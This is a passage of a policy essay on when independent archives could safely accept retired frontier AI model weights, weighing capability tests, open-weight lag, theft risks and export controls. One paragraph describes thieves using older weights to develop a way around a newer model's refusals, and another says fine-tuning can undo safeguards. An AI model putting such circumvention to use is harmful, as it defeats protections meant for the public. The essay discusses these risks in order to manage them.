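| Hacking | Ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro in the simulated attack | GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5; Kimi K3 further ahead | Yes |
| AI research | Weaker overall than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic placed below its threshold | No direct comparison | Probably, under a fixed limit |
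| Biology | Stronger overall than the first ASL-3 model | No direct comparison | Not shown |

On this evidence, an outside archive should not yet accept Sonnet 4.5. It may well qualify, but someone would first have to give it and K3.1 Pro the same biology tests.

### How long a model would wait

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the field and the method. AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The most recent hacking estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from 16 October, is six to seven months. Epoch's estimate for general ability, from May, is four months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability but only about four in hacking. A model must qualify in every field, so the archive should plan around the longest gap, about seven months.

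If *L* is that lag, *m* a safety margin and *a* the model's age at retirement, all in months, the expected wait after retirement is

W = L + m − a,

or nothing if the result is negative. Anthropic retired Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 between 12 and 14 months after releasing them. With a lag of seven months and a margin of three, none of them would have had to wait. A model that its developer withdrew after three months would have to wait another seven.

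The older record is also fairly encouraging. The widest gap on yaroslavvb's chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* is 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3, which matched it in general ability in December 2024. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, anyone who might have wanted to steal it had been able to download an equally capable model for free for about a year.

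However, these estimates cover only gaps that open-weight models have already closed. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With the same lag and margin, Mythos Preview would be due for deposit in February 2027. Yet when AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. An archive can therefore use the formula to decide when to start testing a model, but it should use the test results to decide whether to accept it. There is no comparable estimate for biology to put into the formula.

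### Abilities that the tests miss

Häggström's concern that people may discover a dangerous ability months after a model's release applies equally to an archived model. Testers can miss an ability because they make few attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who tried five times would have a 59% chance of seeing only failures, while a thief with the weights could try hundreds of times.

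Testers also limit how much work a model may do on each attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of hacking task that a model completes half the time, in hours of a human expert's work. When the testers raised the limit to ten million tokens and reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, the figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Testers sometimes leave out standard techniques. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not let the model reason step by step or had not picked the best of several answers, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model.

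These errors are dangerous only when they affect the archived model. AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' capabilities, which only delays archiving unnecessarily. Testers should therefore put the most effort into evaluating the model that is about to enter the archive.

### Old weights with new training

Even a perfect test would measure only the model's capabilities on the day of deposit, and more training could raise them later. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), both use the same base model, and "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. Epoch AI later ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. In another Epoch study, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build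 working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

A thief could improve an archived model in the same way, but anyone could apply the same training to an open-weight model without stealing anything. The archived model becomes a greater marginal risk only if it gains more from the training than the open-weight model does, perhaps because its developer trained it on better data. The models' scores before the additional training may not reveal this difference, so testers should fine-tune both models before comparing them.

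Fine-tuning also helps with models from which a developer has removed dangerous knowledge. An open-weight model may do better than the archived one on ordinary biology questions because it is more capable in general, yet lack the few details that would help someone make a weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews attempts to filter such details out of training data. Some greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did not work. Filtering seems to be more durable when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a niche topic. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity.

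The open-weight model is a good guide to what a thief would gain from the archive only if attackers can easily restore the knowledge that was filtered out of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical issue is how much data, skill and money this takes. An archive should count an ability as public only if attackers could restore it with far fewer resources than a theft would take.

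### What else a thief could learn from old weights

A model below the capability threshold can still contain sensitive information. A rival could study its architecture for design ideas that the developer still uses. Language models also memorise some of their training text, and someone with the weights can search for private or copyrighted passages without a provider cutting off their access. Both risks can remain after the model's abilities become ordinary.

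Stolen weights could also help people attack newer models. Developers sometimes build several releases on one base, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. An attacker who had the older model's weights could use them to develop a way around its refusals, then try it on a newer model still on sale. The archive could ask the developer which of its current models share a base with the one it is depositing, and wait until the developer has retired them all. Researchers might then have to wait years longer than the capability comparison requires.

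### The models that stay out

The rule excludes the models whose safety claims most need independent checking. When a company reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, outside researchers have good reason to repeat the tests, but the model is unlikely to qualify for an outside archive. Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4.6 is a good example because the company itself called it partly subjective.

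People will have been using a model for months by the time it qualifies for archiving, so checks on the archived copy cannot prevent harm in that period. They can still show whether the developer's tests were reliable, which affects how much people should trust the developer's claims about later models. Researchers who need to check a current model would have to work inside the company, as METR does at Anthropic, or query the model through the public service while it is still available.

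If an open-weight model can do everything a retired model could, it can replace the retired model for many researchers as well as for thieves. The archive is then mainly useful for repeating experiments on that exact model and for comparing generations of models. Dong and colleagues found 1,348 papers whose closed models were all no longer available, which shows that there is demand for these uses, but the archive would offer little to someone who just wanted a capable model to study.

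### Delay, review and removal

When a capability test gives an uncertain result, the simplest remedy is to delay the deposit. The developer keeps the weights offline and offers them for testing again every six months or so. This adds no outside copy in the meantime, but researchers still depend on the developer to stay in business and keep its word. A developer that disliked outside scrutiny might keep finding reasons to wait. The deposit contract should therefore name the tests, the passing result and an independent body to run them.

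After deposit, the archive should repeat the tests regularly with the best current tools. The model's marginal risk will usually have fallen because open-weight models will have improved, so the repeat tests are mainly meant to catch surprises. Testing for hacking ability is cheap compared with guarding a vault. AISI estimates that one full run of its simulated attack costs about $85 for Opus 4.5, so ten runs would cost about $850. Expert staff and the security needed whenever the weights are in use cost more.

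If a review finds a serious problem, the archive can remove the model. This is an advantage over publishing the weights, but removal works only if nobody has already taken them. The developer should first confirm that its own copy is intact, so that a false alarm does not destroy the model permanently. Custodians would then have to destroy every archived copy and backup. Researchers in the middle of a project would lose access, so the archive should tell them in advance what could trigger a removal.

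### Small versions for research

An archive could also hold a small version instead of the full model. Upadhyay, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that governments require large AI companies to release "analog models", scaled-down models trained similarly to the company's largest ones and distilled from them. Anyone could download these and use them for interpretability research and safety checks, while the full weights stayed private. They cite research in which safety and interpretability methods developed on small models also worked on very large ones. They expect the extra cost to be minimal, because a company could reuse the data and machines it already has.

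This would suit researchers developing a method. For example, they could use the small version to develop a new way to detect deception, then ask for a short session with the full model. The small version would also be safer to hold, because a model distilled into a much smaller one usually loses much of its ability.

A small copy of a frontier model would not replace the original for replication. Emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. A researcher who failed to find it in a small copy of GPT-4o could not tell whether the original finding was wrong or the copy was too different. Testing a small copy also cannot establish whether the large model crossed a capability threshold, since the copy may lack the dangerous ability. Developers would also have to test each small copy before releasing it, because they could not take it back.

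### The June 2026 order and foreign researchers

A government may impose its own restrictions on models, at short notice and by nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to issue an order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of those powers for such a purpose. According to Anthropic's statement, it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

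According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department wrote to Anthropic to withdraw the restriction and said the company no longer needed a licence for exports, re-exports or "deemed exports" of the models. A deemed export happens when someone gives a foreign national access to controlled technology within the United States.

A similar order would disrupt any American archive with international staff or visitors. The June order covered all access, so it would have stopped a foreign researcher from sending a model even one question, even if the weights could not leave the building. Anthropic cut off all of its users. An archive with a few hundred vetted researchers could instead check each person's nationality in advance and stay open to US citizens, unless the only person able to maintain the system was a foreigner. Greenberg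 Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

The order would also complicate an escrow deposit. If opening it takes three of five key holders, and no three live in one country, at least one person outside the US must always take part. Lawyers would have to decide whether a foreigner who contributes a key share, but never uses the model, has gained access to it. An archive abroad could face a similar problem in sending a model to a partner in a third country, because US controls can extend to re-exports. Keeping a separate copy in each country would avoid some of these problems, but each copy would add a trust boundary.

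The threshold rule might make such an order less likely, because a government has less reason to restrict a model when foreigners can download an equally capable one. But it would not rule one out, since the June order stayed in force for over two weeks despite Anthropic's objection that other public models could find the same flaws. An archive with foreign users should agree with them beforehand on what happens to unfinished experiments, and store results separately from the weights so that researchers can keep analysing the results if a government cuts off the model.
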